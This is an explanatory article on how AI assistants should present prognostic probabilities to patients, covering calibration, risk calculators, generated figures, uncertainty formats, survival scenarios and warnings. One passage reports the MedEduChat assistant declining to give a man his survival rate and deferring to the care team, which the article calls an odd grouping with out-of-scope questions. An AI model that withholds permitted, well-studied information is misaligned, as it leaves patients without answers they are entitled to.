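# How clinical AI assistants should report survival and complication risks to patients

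## Prognostic probabilities and the assistants that report them

A prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will go, including whether the patient will recover, how long she is likely to live, and what a treatment may do to her. A prognostic probability expresses this forecast as a number: the chance that a stated outcome, such as death or a complication, happens to a patient within a stated time. Patients who got such numbers used to get them from a clinician, a leaflet or a website. Many now ask an AI system, usually one that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. How such a system should answer is partly an old problem, because researchers have spent decades testing how people understand medical numbers, though mostly for use in leaflets and web pages.

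A hypothetical example shows what a reported risk should include. A woman has had surgery for a cancer found early, and her doctor offers her an extra drug. Of 100 people like her, 80 are alive after ten years without the drug and 84 with it. Of 100 who take it, 3 have a serious complication within those ten years.

Each of these figures has an outcome, the event being counted, and a time horizon, the period the probability covers. Being alive after ten years is a different outcome from being alive and free of cancer, and "serious complication" could mean a week in hospital or permanent damage to the heart. A group with 80 in 100 alive after ten years might well have 97 in 100 alive after two, so a patient who hears only "80% survival" may wrongly apply it to the next year or to her whole life.

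People most easily overlook the reference class, the group of past patients used to calculate the probability. "People like her" could mean women of her age with her stage of cancer, or every adult with a tumour in the same organ, and the two groups will give different figures. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people, which makes the figure less precise. Unless a model extrapolates, a ten-year figure can only come from people who began treatment at least ten years ago, when treatment may have been worse.

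The number still describes a group. If 100 people take a drug that saves four of them and kills nobody, then 80 would have lived without it and 16 die despite it, and no one can predict which of these outcomes a patient will have. Whether the figure is reliable is a separate question of calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

### Numbers in a shared decision

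A doctor tells a patient that 80 of 100 people like her survive without a drug, that 84 survive with it, and that 3 have complications from it. The figure she most needs, the benefit of the drug, is missing. To find it, she has to see that 80 and 84 both count survivors out of 100 similar people, and subtract. When she compares the 4 extra survivors with the 3 complications, she also has to notice that one number counts lives and the other counts complications. Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers in this way, varies widely among patients, and someone who reads and talks fluently may still have little of it.

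Whether she should take the drug also depends on what matters to her. One patient would accept almost any side effect for a 4 in 100 better chance of being alive; another, perhaps older or already worn out by treatment, would not, and neither is making a mistake. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, using both the evidence and the patient's values. This requires evidence in a form patients can easily understand and compare, according to *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, a paper by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), a collaboration that sets quality standards for such aids.

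A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or web page that states the decision, lays out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane systematic review, pooled 209 randomised trials of such aids with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, from joint replacement to prostate cancer screening.

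In the 107 trials that measured knowledge, people who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had usual care. In the 25 trials that measured whether people perceived their risks accurately (7,796 participants), aid users were 1.94 times as likely to do so. At that ratio, if 30 in 100 patients perceived their risks accurately under usual care, about 58 in 100 would with an aid. The reviewers rated the certainty of both results as high. They found no difference in regret, and using an aid during the consultation added only about a minute and a half.

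These are large effects for a leaflet or a video, and they are the best reason to think that patients can take in prognostic numbers. But usual care in these trials could mean general information or no information, so the trials mostly compare an aid with very little. They don't show whether a designer should write "84 in 100" or draw a picture. The reviewers also stopped searching in March 2022, before chatbots reached the public. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review, an aid should supplement the consultation and not replace it, but someone typing a question to an assistant may not have a consultation.

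### What patients can ask in late 2026

The most familiar kind of assistant is the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. It found that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, including 22% who had used one to learn about treatments and 22% who had asked about a diagnosis from a doctor. Pew's list did not include prognosis, so the survey does not show how many people ask chatbots how long they will live. Using chatbots for health was more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%), who are more likely to face that question.

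In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues sorted 25,000 user messages from 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, using a scheme they developed with two clinicians. The scheme has separate codes for questions about how a disease progresses, how well a treatment works and what its side effects are, which together cover everything the invented patient would want to know. Treatment questions were among the most common. More than half of the conversations consisted of a single exchange, and users often left out details that an answer would depend on. Similarly, Google's *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists risk assessment and disease progression among the recurring themes in questions to the Gemini app.

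In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on 53 questions drawn from search trends, online forums, patient communities and professional material. Survival time and survival rates made up one of the five topic groups. They asked each chatbot every question once in April 2026, and five raters judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The share of safe answers ranged from 62% for DeepSeek to 91% for Gemini, and only the difference between these two was statistically significant.

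In that study, an answer could fail the safety rating either for predicting survival as a certainty or for omitting a reminder that AI information should not replace a clinician's advice, so the percentages mix dangerous answers with incomplete ones. The design also ruled out follow-up questions. As Jiang and colleagues point out, real patients may ask without giving their stage, pathology or earlier treatment, and a good clinician would ask for those details. A chatbot that answers at once has to choose a reference class itself, and one as broad as "everyone with lung cancer" fits almost no individual patient.

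A doctor quoted in Newswav's *AI chatbots are offering cancer patients alternatives to chemo* remembers patients arriving in tears because a chatbot had given them six to twelve months to live. This is one doctor's recollection, and we don't know what the patients had typed. The forecast as they retold it included an outcome and a time horizon but no reference class. The urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy, whom Sim (2026) interviewed for *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, thinks that people turn to chatbots for "relief from the burden of uncertainty". If so, a probability will often disappoint them, because a figure such as 84 in 100 people alive after ten years measures the uncertainty without removing it.

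Assistants linked to medical records could in principle supply the missing reference class, because they can look up a patient's age, stage and treatment. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes one such assistant, MedEduChat, which was built at the Mayo Clinic and tried with 15 men whose prostate cancer had not spread. The men's confidence in managing their health rose from 9.9 to 13.9 on a 16-point scale, though the study had no comparison group. When one man asked, "What is my survival rate?", MedEduChat gave no figure, and it referred such questions to the care team.

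This is abstention, an assistant's failure to give a number when asked about a chance. Hao and colleagues cite the survival question, along with one about giving up whole milk, as examples of queries that were hard to answer and beyond the system's scope. The grouping is odd, since researchers have studied survival with localised prostate cancer far more thoroughly than they have studied milk. Wei Liu, who co-wrote the study, also lists the survival question first among patients' common questions in UroToday's *Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent*. The caution has some merit, however. The man who asked about his survival rate also said that some of the words sounded scary, especially where "death" came up. The clinicians on the project warned that records contain errors, gaps and confusing abbreviations, any of which could put a patient in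 the wrong reference class.

General assistants are already starting to link to patients' records. Users in the United States have been able to connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). It is unclear how many will want to. Among people who use chatbots for health, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

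Clinics have also begun to use chatbots with their own patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients at a Boston practice chat with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE took each patient's history by text and then presented possible diagnoses. A doctor watched live and talked to the patient afterwards. No supervisor had to stop a chat, and AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases.

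*The Lancet* has since published the study, which had 98 patients according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The article also reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. AMIE's job was to suggest diagnoses, not prognoses, so the trial did not test survival numbers. It does suggest that merely mentioning a grave possibility can do harm, even with a doctor watching.

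An assistant can also run a validated risk calculator, a statistical model that researchers have fitted to the records of past patients and then checked on other patients. The assistant asks for details such as age and disease stage, enters them into the calculator and reports the result. This is a relayed number, meaning one that comes from a model or published study. A general chatbot may instead produce a generated number, which has no calculation or source behind it, and the two can look identical on the screen.

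There is little evidence on patients using such front ends. *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making* analyses the closest example, a trial of a decision aid about people's own risk of coronary heart disease. The share of participants with an accurate idea of their risk rose by 33 percentage points after they saw the aid. This figure compares the same people before and after, so some of the gain may come from answering the same question twice.

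### The evidence on formats

None of this shows how an assistant should present "84 in 100" to a patient. The main source on that question is Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of research on communicating health numbers to the public. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, count 1,119 findings on probabilities from 316 papers. The review included only studies that gave lay people the same health numbers in two or more formats and measured the result quantitatively. This excluded interview studies and, as the reviewers acknowledge in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, many good studies from human factors research. The last search took place in September 2020, according to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*,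 an earlier paper from the same project. The evidence therefore predates public chatbots and concerns how people interpret numbers they are shown, without a machine they can question.

One study can produce several findings. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of an experiment that shows treatment risks as percentages, icon arrays (grids of figures with those affected coloured in) or bar charts. The experimenters measure whether people remember the numbers, whether they can pick out the treatment most likely to help, and which treatment they choose. Comparing three pairs of formats on three outcomes gives nine findings. The total of 1,119 findings is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, because findings from one experiment share its participants and flaws.

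The reviewers grouped the findings by the task the reader had to perform, and the invented patient faces most of these tasks. Reading her chance of being alive with the drug, 84 in 100, is a point task. Judging how much the drug adds, from 80 to 84, is a difference task. Weighing that gain against the 3 complications is a synthesis task, and following how the number of survivors falls from year to year would be a time-trend task. Within each task, the reviewers distinguished up to ten sets of outcomes. Some concern understanding, such as recalling a number or calculating with it. Others concern how large a chance feels, whether people trust the information, which format they like, and what they intend to do.

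They then graded the evidence for each comparison of formats, within one task and one outcome, as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. Each grade applies only to that comparison, task and outcome. Grades measure confidence, not size of effect, so strong evidence can show that two formats do equally well.

Once the research is sorted this way, no format is best overall, and Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker regard this as perhaps the project's most fundamental lesson. For example, one way of stating a benefit may make a treatment seem more effective but leave people worse at working out what it would do for them. Averaging the two results into a single score would hide the conflict.

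The conflict matters for an assistant because the "best" format can come to mean the most persuasive one. If a company judged its assistant by how many patients start the drug, it would choose a format based on the findings on behavioural intention. A company that wanted the patient to weigh 4 extra survivors against 3 complications and reach her own view would need the findings on comparison and calculation, which may well support a different format.

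## Whether the number is reliable and how to state its uncertainty

A clear format helps only if the figure is roughly right. If 70 of 100 women like the invented patient live ten years with the drug, then telling her "84 in 100" misleads her in any format, and more so in one she understands well. A designer therefore has to know where each figure comes from and how closely figures from that source match patients' actual outcomes.

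### How calibration works

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p it gives, a share p of the patients with that prediction go on to have the outcome:

P(outcome | predicted probability = p) = p

Suppose an assistant tells 200 patients that they have an 80% chance of being alive in ten years, and 150 of them are. The observed share is 75%, so the predictions were 5 percentage points too high. Some of that gap could be luck. Even if all 200 had an 80% chance, the number of survivors would differ from the expected 160 by ten or more a little under one time in ten. A proper test of calibration therefore needs many patients and must follow them for the whole period the prediction covers.

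Most models give many different probabilities, so researchers sort patients into groups with similar predictions and compare each group with its outcomes. *Before the Clinic* (2025) defines *expected calibration error* as the average gap between prediction and outcome across these groups, weighted by group size. If another 100 patients heard "40%" and 45 of them lived, their prediction would be 5 points off, as it was for the original 200. The expected calibration error would be (200/300 × 5) + (100/300 × 5) = 5 points. But the average prediction for all 300 would be 66.7%, and 65% of them would have lived. The overall gap is less than 2 points because the overestimate for one group partly offsets the underestimate for the other.

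Calibration is also different from ranking. A model that reports half of each patient's true risk still puts patients in the right order, but every probability it gives is too low. Researchers usually score ranking by the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who lived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking helps a hospital decide whom to see first, but a patient who asks about her own chances needs an accurate probability.

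Models that rank patients well by risk often give inaccurate probabilities. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) reported 290 calibration tests on purpose-built survival models for five types of cancer, and 166 of them rejected the hypothesis that the probabilities were correct. Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit outcomes in a separate set of patients, corrected much of the error without changing the ranking.

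### Numbers an assistant relays

To give a patient a number from a risk model, an assistant has to pick a suitable model, collect the patient's details, run the calculation and report the result, and errors can occur at every step.

Choosing a risk model also means choosing a reference class, the group of patients with whom the person is compared. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested an intensive-care model on patients from two hospital databases, after correcting its probabilities using patients from the first. On other patients from the first database, the calibration slope was 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is ideal. On patients from the second, it fell to 0.72. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so people with a high predicted risk die less often than the model predicts and people with a low one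 die more often. The paper concludes that any new setting would need its own correction.

Reference classes also become outdated. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes a public tool that estimates the chance of having a baby through in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), using data from British patients treated between 1999 and 2008. Treatment has improved since then, and the tool does not account for body mass index or smoking, which both affect fertility. Another team checked the model on more recent patients abroad, so old data need not make a prediction useless. The tool also displays results to two decimal places, such as 35.04%, which suggests a precision that no IVF prediction has. Of 37 patients who gave feedback, 24% said they didn't understand their results. The most common question was whether the prediction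 still applied to someone with a characteristic the tool had not asked about.

With hundreds of calculators available, the assistant may choose the wrong one. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on 118 tasks worded loosely, as a clinician might word them, without naming a calculator. Even strong models such as Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble picking all the calculators a task required, and the models tended not to use the tools they had for arithmetic. Newer models may do better, but patients are likely to word their questions more loosely than clinicians do.

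The next step is collecting inputs. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) classifies the errors that language models make in medical calculations, and one category is calculating without a required input, such as weight or age group. This is a serious problem for patient-facing assistants because users often leave out details that an answer depends on, as Paruchuri and colleagues found. The invented patient may not know her tumour's grade. If the assistant fills in an average grade, the calculator returns a figure for an average patient, and nothing on the screen shows the substitution. It would be better to ask her for the grade, or to give the results for each possible grade.

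Small error rates on individual inputs can add up to a much larger error rate in the final answers. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had a small language model extract the inputs for 55 medical calculators from patient notes and pass them to code that did the arithmetic. The model got 97.5% of the inputs right, and 86.7% of the 1,100 final answers were correct, compared with 62.7% for the best prompt-only approach. The calculators need about six inputs each. If each input has a 97.5% chance of being right, all six will be right about 86% of the time, close to the observed 86.7%. The match is partly luck, because some of the wrong answers broke the benchmark's output rules and were unrelated to the inputs.

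The calculation is the safest step, but the code for it can contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports over 20 errors in the official calculators of the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues used, though they tested on a corrected release. Some formulas had wrong coefficients, and typing errors in two scores silently set some components to zero, which makes a sick patient look healthier than she is.

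Finally, the assistant can misstate the result when putting it into a sentence. It may drop the time horizon from a ten-year figure or change "alive" to "cured". *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that connects GPT-4 to QRisk3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and to the paper and clinical guidelines behind it. As a safeguard, users can see which tool the assistant used and what inputs it entered. The system answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4 alone.

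GPT-4's failures alone illustrate most of the errors above. When Imrie and colleagues asked GPT-4 which 21 factors QRisk3 uses, it left out at least one every time, and in nine of ten answers it added factors that the calculator does not use, such as asthma. It also gave an outdated age range for risk scoring, because the guideline had changed in May 2023 and the model's training data ended in April. The researchers wrote the questions themselves from a clinician's point of view and did not include badly posed ones, so a patient's half-remembered account of her test results would be harder for the model to handle.

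All of these tests on calculators measure whether the assistant reproduces the calculator's answer, not whether that answer matches what happens to patients. An assistant can therefore pass them by accurately reporting the output of a badly calibrated model.

### Numbers a language model generates

Nobody can trace an error in a generated number to a particular step, but researchers can still compare generated numbers with outcomes, as they would any other predictions.

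In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a patient's question. They turned the records of patients with five types of cancer into short written descriptions and asked GPT-5.6-Sol for the probability that each patient would be alive at six-month intervals up to ten years. The records came from a public dataset and a private network of 51 American hospitals. For comparison, they trained a random survival forest, a standard statistical model, on other patients from the same sources.

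GPT-5.6-Sol predicted survival time surprisingly well. For lung cancer in the public data, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer, its error was smaller than the trained model's, at 5.52 years compared with 6.58. But it ranked patients less accurately than the trained model for every cancer in both datasets, and it failed a calibration test for all five cancers in the public data. The paper is inconsistent about calibration in the private data. Its results section reports five failures, but its discussion counts colorectal and prostate cancer as passes.

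GPT-5.6-Sol's average survival curves were closest to actual survival in the first three to five years, then fell increasingly below it. The invented patient is asking about ten years, so a figure generated for her would probably be too pessimistic.

Smaller models' predictions are also too pessimistic, by a much wider margin. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave Qwen3-8B the hospital discharge summaries of people with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each would die within 90 days. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording of the question and 36% with another, but only 16% died. With the first wording, the model was right 47% of the time, while predicting survival for everyone would have been right 84% of the time.

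Zhan and colleagues also tried giving the model a kind of reference class by showing it the summaries and outcomes of five similar patients before each patient's summary. The share of predicted deaths dropped to 18%, an apparent improvement, but five random patients had the same effect. Both kinds of example made the model worse at ranking patients than the same wording with the summary alone. Its predictions followed the number of deaths among the examples, and there was no sign that it learned anything from what had happened to similar patients. A stronger method of finding similar patients helped a little, but the ranking was still worse than with no examples.

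A model for quick medical decisions, described in *MedJev* (2026), also greatly overestimated the risk of dying in hospital. Its average predicted risk was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of patients died. When researchers adjusted the probabilities using recorded outcomes, the expected calibration error fell from 28.6 percentage points to 0.7. However, an adjustment fitted to one task did not reliably help on another. This is a problem for a general chatbot, which answers questions about many diseases and seldom has outcome data for the people who ask.

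Generated numbers can also change between attempts. In *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, researchers asked versions of GPT-4 three times whether each stroke patient would survive to leave hospital, and got inconsistent answers for 18% to 30% of patients. GPT-5.6-Sol was steadier, and its predictions of survival time for the same patient typically varied by about three months over three runs. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that a prediction is correct.

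Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not tell a patient much about whether its answer is right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave medical exam questions to nine models and asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Typical ratings ran from 90 to 100, and for most of the models they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a model's software assigned to its chosen answer was a much better guide to whether the answer was right, but ordinary users never see it. The researchers ran these tests in 2024 on models that are now old, and the questions had known answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

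Generated numbers may be justified where no validated model exists, which is where Zambrano Chaves and colleagues think they are most useful. They still advise treating these numbers as rough estimates, not personal predictions. An assistant with a validated calculator has little reason to generate a figure.

### One person's fate, and doubt about the estimate

Even if the figure of 84 in 100 is perfectly calibrated, it describes a group and can't show what will happen to any one member. It also may not be the best figure for the invented patient. Suppose half of the women told "84" have a slow-growing tumour and a 95% chance, and the other half have a faster-growing one and a 73% chance. The average is 84%, so the model passes a calibration test, but its figure is 11 points off for every woman in the group. A model that took tumour type into account would give each woman a better figure.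 More details would help, but only up to a point, since even the trained survival model's predictions in Zambrano Chaves and colleagues' study were off by over two years on average for lung cancer patients.

For the same reason, a single outcome can't show that a prediction was wrong. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 ranked stroke patients by risk of death very well, scoring 0.89. It gave those who survived an average risk of 31.5%, which could still be accurate because most people with a true risk of 3 in 10 survive. Only the death rate among all patients with similar predictions could show whether 31.5% was too high.

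The patient's future is uncertain even if 84 in 100 is exactly right, and the figure may also be wrong because researchers calculated it from a limited number of people. If they had followed 100 women taking the drug and 84 had lived, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 76 to 90 in 100. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) If they had followed 10,000 women and the same proportion had lived, it would run from about 83 to 85. The larger study would give a more precise estimate, but the woman's own future would be almost as unpredictable.

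The drug's benefit is more uncertain, in proportion to its size, than the survival figures are. If a trial had 1,000 women in each group, each survival figure would be accurate to within about 2 or 3 percentage points, but the gain of 4 extra survivors per 100 could be anything from about 1 to 7. An assistant that gives a narrow range for a patient's survival but only "4 in 100" for the benefit leaves out the larger uncertainty, which is the one that matters for her choice.

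A confidence interval also accounts only for chance in which patients were included in the study. It does not widen if the people studied were younger than the patient, if their treatment was fifteen years out of date, or if the assistant entered the wrong stage. These errors can easily be larger than the interval.

### Ways to state the doubt

An assistant can give a range in place of a single number, such as "between 82 and 86 of 100". It can add a sentence on what the figure cannot do, or describe the quality of the data. (Its choice of words such as "possibly" raises problems of its own.)

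It is unclear whether showing people the uncertainty around a probability makes the chance seem larger or more worrying. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), part of the Making Numbers Meaningful review, compared studies that gave people a single figure with studies that showed a range of numbers or a graph of the uncertainty. In five results, people who saw the uncertainty thought the chance was larger or worried more. The other results showed no difference. The reviewers graded the evidence insufficient because it was inconsistent. A single finding suggested that a wide interval, but not a narrow one, raises the perceived chance.

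These studies measured how big a chance seemed to people, not whether they understood the range. Work on understanding is less encouraging, even with professionals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a staffing tool with 16 hospital workers, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The tool showed the forecast demand for care as a line, with a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, the range in which demand was likely to fall. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast.

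The participants were good at finding the days when the shift plan needed changing, scoring about 0.94 out of 1, but they scored between 0.3 and 0.4 when asked which day had the most or least uncertain forecast. Many picked the day when the band reached its highest or lowest point and ignored its width. An information button explained how to read the band, but people who read the explanation made the same mistake. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??"

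The study was small, and nurses planning shifts are in a different position from a patient thinking about her own death. Lower confidence may also be the right response to an uncertain forecast. But the nurses used charts like these at work, so an assistant should not expect a frightened patient to do better with a shaded band. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest written warnings as an alternative.

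An assistant could explain the limits of an estimate with a sentence such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person". Ancker and colleagues found three studies of such explanations, and the explanations didn't change how large the chance seemed in any of them. Their review grades these same three findings as moderate evidence in one place and weak evidence in another. The result is mildly reassuring because such a sentence probably won't distort how readers see the number, but it doesn't show that readers learned anything from it.

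A statement of data quality can be more specific. Sivaprasad and Reiter describe a simple heart disease model with an overall accuracy of 92%, in which one "low risk" prediction rests on 1,519 people and another on 19. Two patients could therefore get the same answer with very different amounts of evidence behind it. For the invented patient, an assistant could say how many women the figure comes from, when they were treated, and how they differed from her. This would also answer the question that users of the IVF tool kept asking. Ancker and colleagues' comparisons of ways to express uncertainty include no statement of this kind, so its effect on patients is unknown.

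### Best-case, typical and worst-case survival times

People with advanced cancer often ask "How long have I got?" The usual answer is the median, the time by which half of similar patients have died. On its own, the median is easy to mistake for a deadline, though half of patients live longer, some much longer.

A simple model shows how wide the spread is. If survival falls exponentially, the risk of dying stays the same from month to month, and with a median of 12 months the share still alive after t months is

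S(t) = 0.5^(t/12)

Half of patients are alive at 12 months and a quarter at 24. If S(t) is the share still alive at t months, then t = 12 × log S(t) / log 0.5. One patient in ten therefore dies within about 1.8 months (S(t) = 0.9), the middle half live between 5 and 24 months (S(t) = 0.75 and 0.25), and one in ten lives beyond about 40 months (S(t) = 0.1).

The exponential curve is a reasonable starting point in incurable cancer. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* plotted one with a 12-month median against the actual survival of 102 newly referred patients. It also found a correlation of 0.60 between each patient's predicted and actual survival, which is a strong association, but many patients still die much earlier or later than predicted.

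A Sydney group that includes Belinda Kiely and Martin Stockler turned this spread into a rule that a doctor can apply without a computer. The doctor multiplies the median by a quarter for the worst case, by a half and by two for the ends of the typical range, and by three for the best case.

| Scenario | Exponential curve, 12-month median | Published multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (one in ten) | under 1.8 months | under 3 months |
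| Typical (middle half) | 5 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Best case (one in ten) | over 40 months | over 36 months |

The largest difference is in early deaths. On an exponential curve, 16 in 100 patients die within three months, not 10. One likely reason is that clinical trials tend to leave out the sickest patients, so fewer people die early in trials than in ordinary clinics. The higher figure might be more appropriate for a patient too ill to join a trial.

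The accuracy of the multiples also depends on the shape of the survival curve. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma receiving immunotherapy* checked the multiples against trial results. The worst-case multiple was accurate for four of five groups taking targeted drugs but for none of the ten groups on immunotherapy. Immunotherapy often fails early in some patients and works for years in others, and a fixed multiple of the median cannot fit such a curve. An assistant that has the survival curve for the right treatment should read the three scenarios directly from it.

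A doctor recalled patients who arrived in tears because a chatbot had told them they had six to twelve months to live. Scenarios would have helped them. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, at most a quarter of patients die between six and twelve months, whatever the median. The chatbot's range therefore probably excluded most people in their position, though it sounded like a careful allowance for uncertainty.

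The scenario rule was once misprinted. In a correction to *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024) replaced a sentence with missing words. The omission had made a 12-month median appear to give a worst case of "36 months or longer". An assistant that quoted the uncorrected sentence would tell a dying patient that she had at least three years to live.

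Their study asked patients, relatives and health professionals what they thought of the three scenarios. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether people who hear the scenarios understand their prognosis or plan better than people who hear only a median. The method also suits only advanced disease. Most women like the invented patient will be alive in ten years, so their median survival lies beyond the data, and any best case calculated from it would be a guess.

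### Warnings that go beyond "AI can make mistakes"

The statements of doubt so far each concern a particular figure, but chatbots also carry a general warning, usually a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better.

In one study, 500 American adults recruited online were randomly assigned to five groups. One group saw only the usual one-line warning. The other four read a series of cards, each describing a risk of chatbots, with an example of a bad answer and a note on what was wrong with it. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about health-specific risks. One group of each kind also read about why chatbots make errors, for example because they generate text by probability. Everyone then viewed the same five ready-made health conversations,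 on topics such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated their trust.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining why the errors happen made no clear difference. For questions about medical facts and about living with a condition, people who had seen the cards also leaned more towards ordinary web search.

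The researchers hoped the cards would make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought this group closer to the others. Only people who already understood chatbots became more confident, and those who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. Many participants wrote that they would now check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

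Less trust is an improvement only if people trusted chatbots too much for the task. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones, and none of the conversations concerned prognosis. A warning that makes a patient doubt everything on the screen will also make her doubt a correct figure from a validated calculator. The comparison group did no card exercise, so some of the effect may come from spending time thinking about risks, regardless of what the cards said.

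Warnings about a prognosis tool can state its error as a number, because the developer can compare past predictions with outcomes and publish the difference. A warning could read: "When researchers checked this calculator on 2,000 women, its ten-year survival figures were about 3 percentage points too high." A patient could use that sentence to adjust her own figure, which a general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen doesn't let her do. Zhou and colleagues argue that warnings about chatbots can't follow the usual advice to state risks as numbers, because nobody can reliably say how often a question leads to harm. That is true of chatbots in general, but prognosis is an exception.

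## Finding out whether and when a patient wants a prognosis

A patient may not want a figure, even a well-calibrated one. She may want it next week but not tonight, or want to hear that the outlook is good without hearing "84 in 100". Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask each patient what she wants to know, and when, before it answers.

### How many want to know, and how many do

The review *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites an American study of 590 people with metastatic cancer, in which 71% wanted to hear their life expectancy but only 17.6% recalled a doctor giving an estimate. Patients in the study typically survived less than six months. Half declined to guess how long they had left. Among the rest, those who recalled a doctor's estimate typically guessed 12 months, and those who recalled none typically guessed 48 months.

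Many patients also misunderstand what their treatment can do. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 people with lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can extend such patients' lives by weeks or months but does not cure them. Yet 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not say that a cure was "not at all likely". This measure is strict, since it counted patients as mistaken even if they thought there was only a small chance of a cure.

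Patients who gave their doctor's communication the highest ratings had 1.9 times the odds of holding this false belief, compared with those who gave the lowest. Weeks and colleagues concluded that doctors may be able to improve patients' understanding, but that patients would perhaps be less satisfied with them as a result. A company that judges its assistant by user ratings has the same problem, because false comfort may well get higher ratings than an accurate answer.

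Some patients underestimate how long they are likely to live. Cascino, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Prognosis and Estimation of Mortality in Ambulatory Patients*, asked 296 people with heart failure to estimate their own life expectancy and compared the answers with estimates from a validated risk model. A third were optimists, who guessed at least one and a half times the model's figure, and 29% were pessimists, who guessed less than half of it. The pessimists expected to live 3.7 years on average, while the model estimated 11.6 years. Symptoms of depression were present in 45% of the pessimists and 13% of the optimists, so an assistant that kept figures from anyone who sounded low would often withhold encouraging news.

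### Who would rather not know

Van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, surveyed 524 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. All had incurable cancers with a typical survival of a year or less. A quarter did not want an estimate of their life expectancy, and 31% did not want to know their chance of dying within a year.

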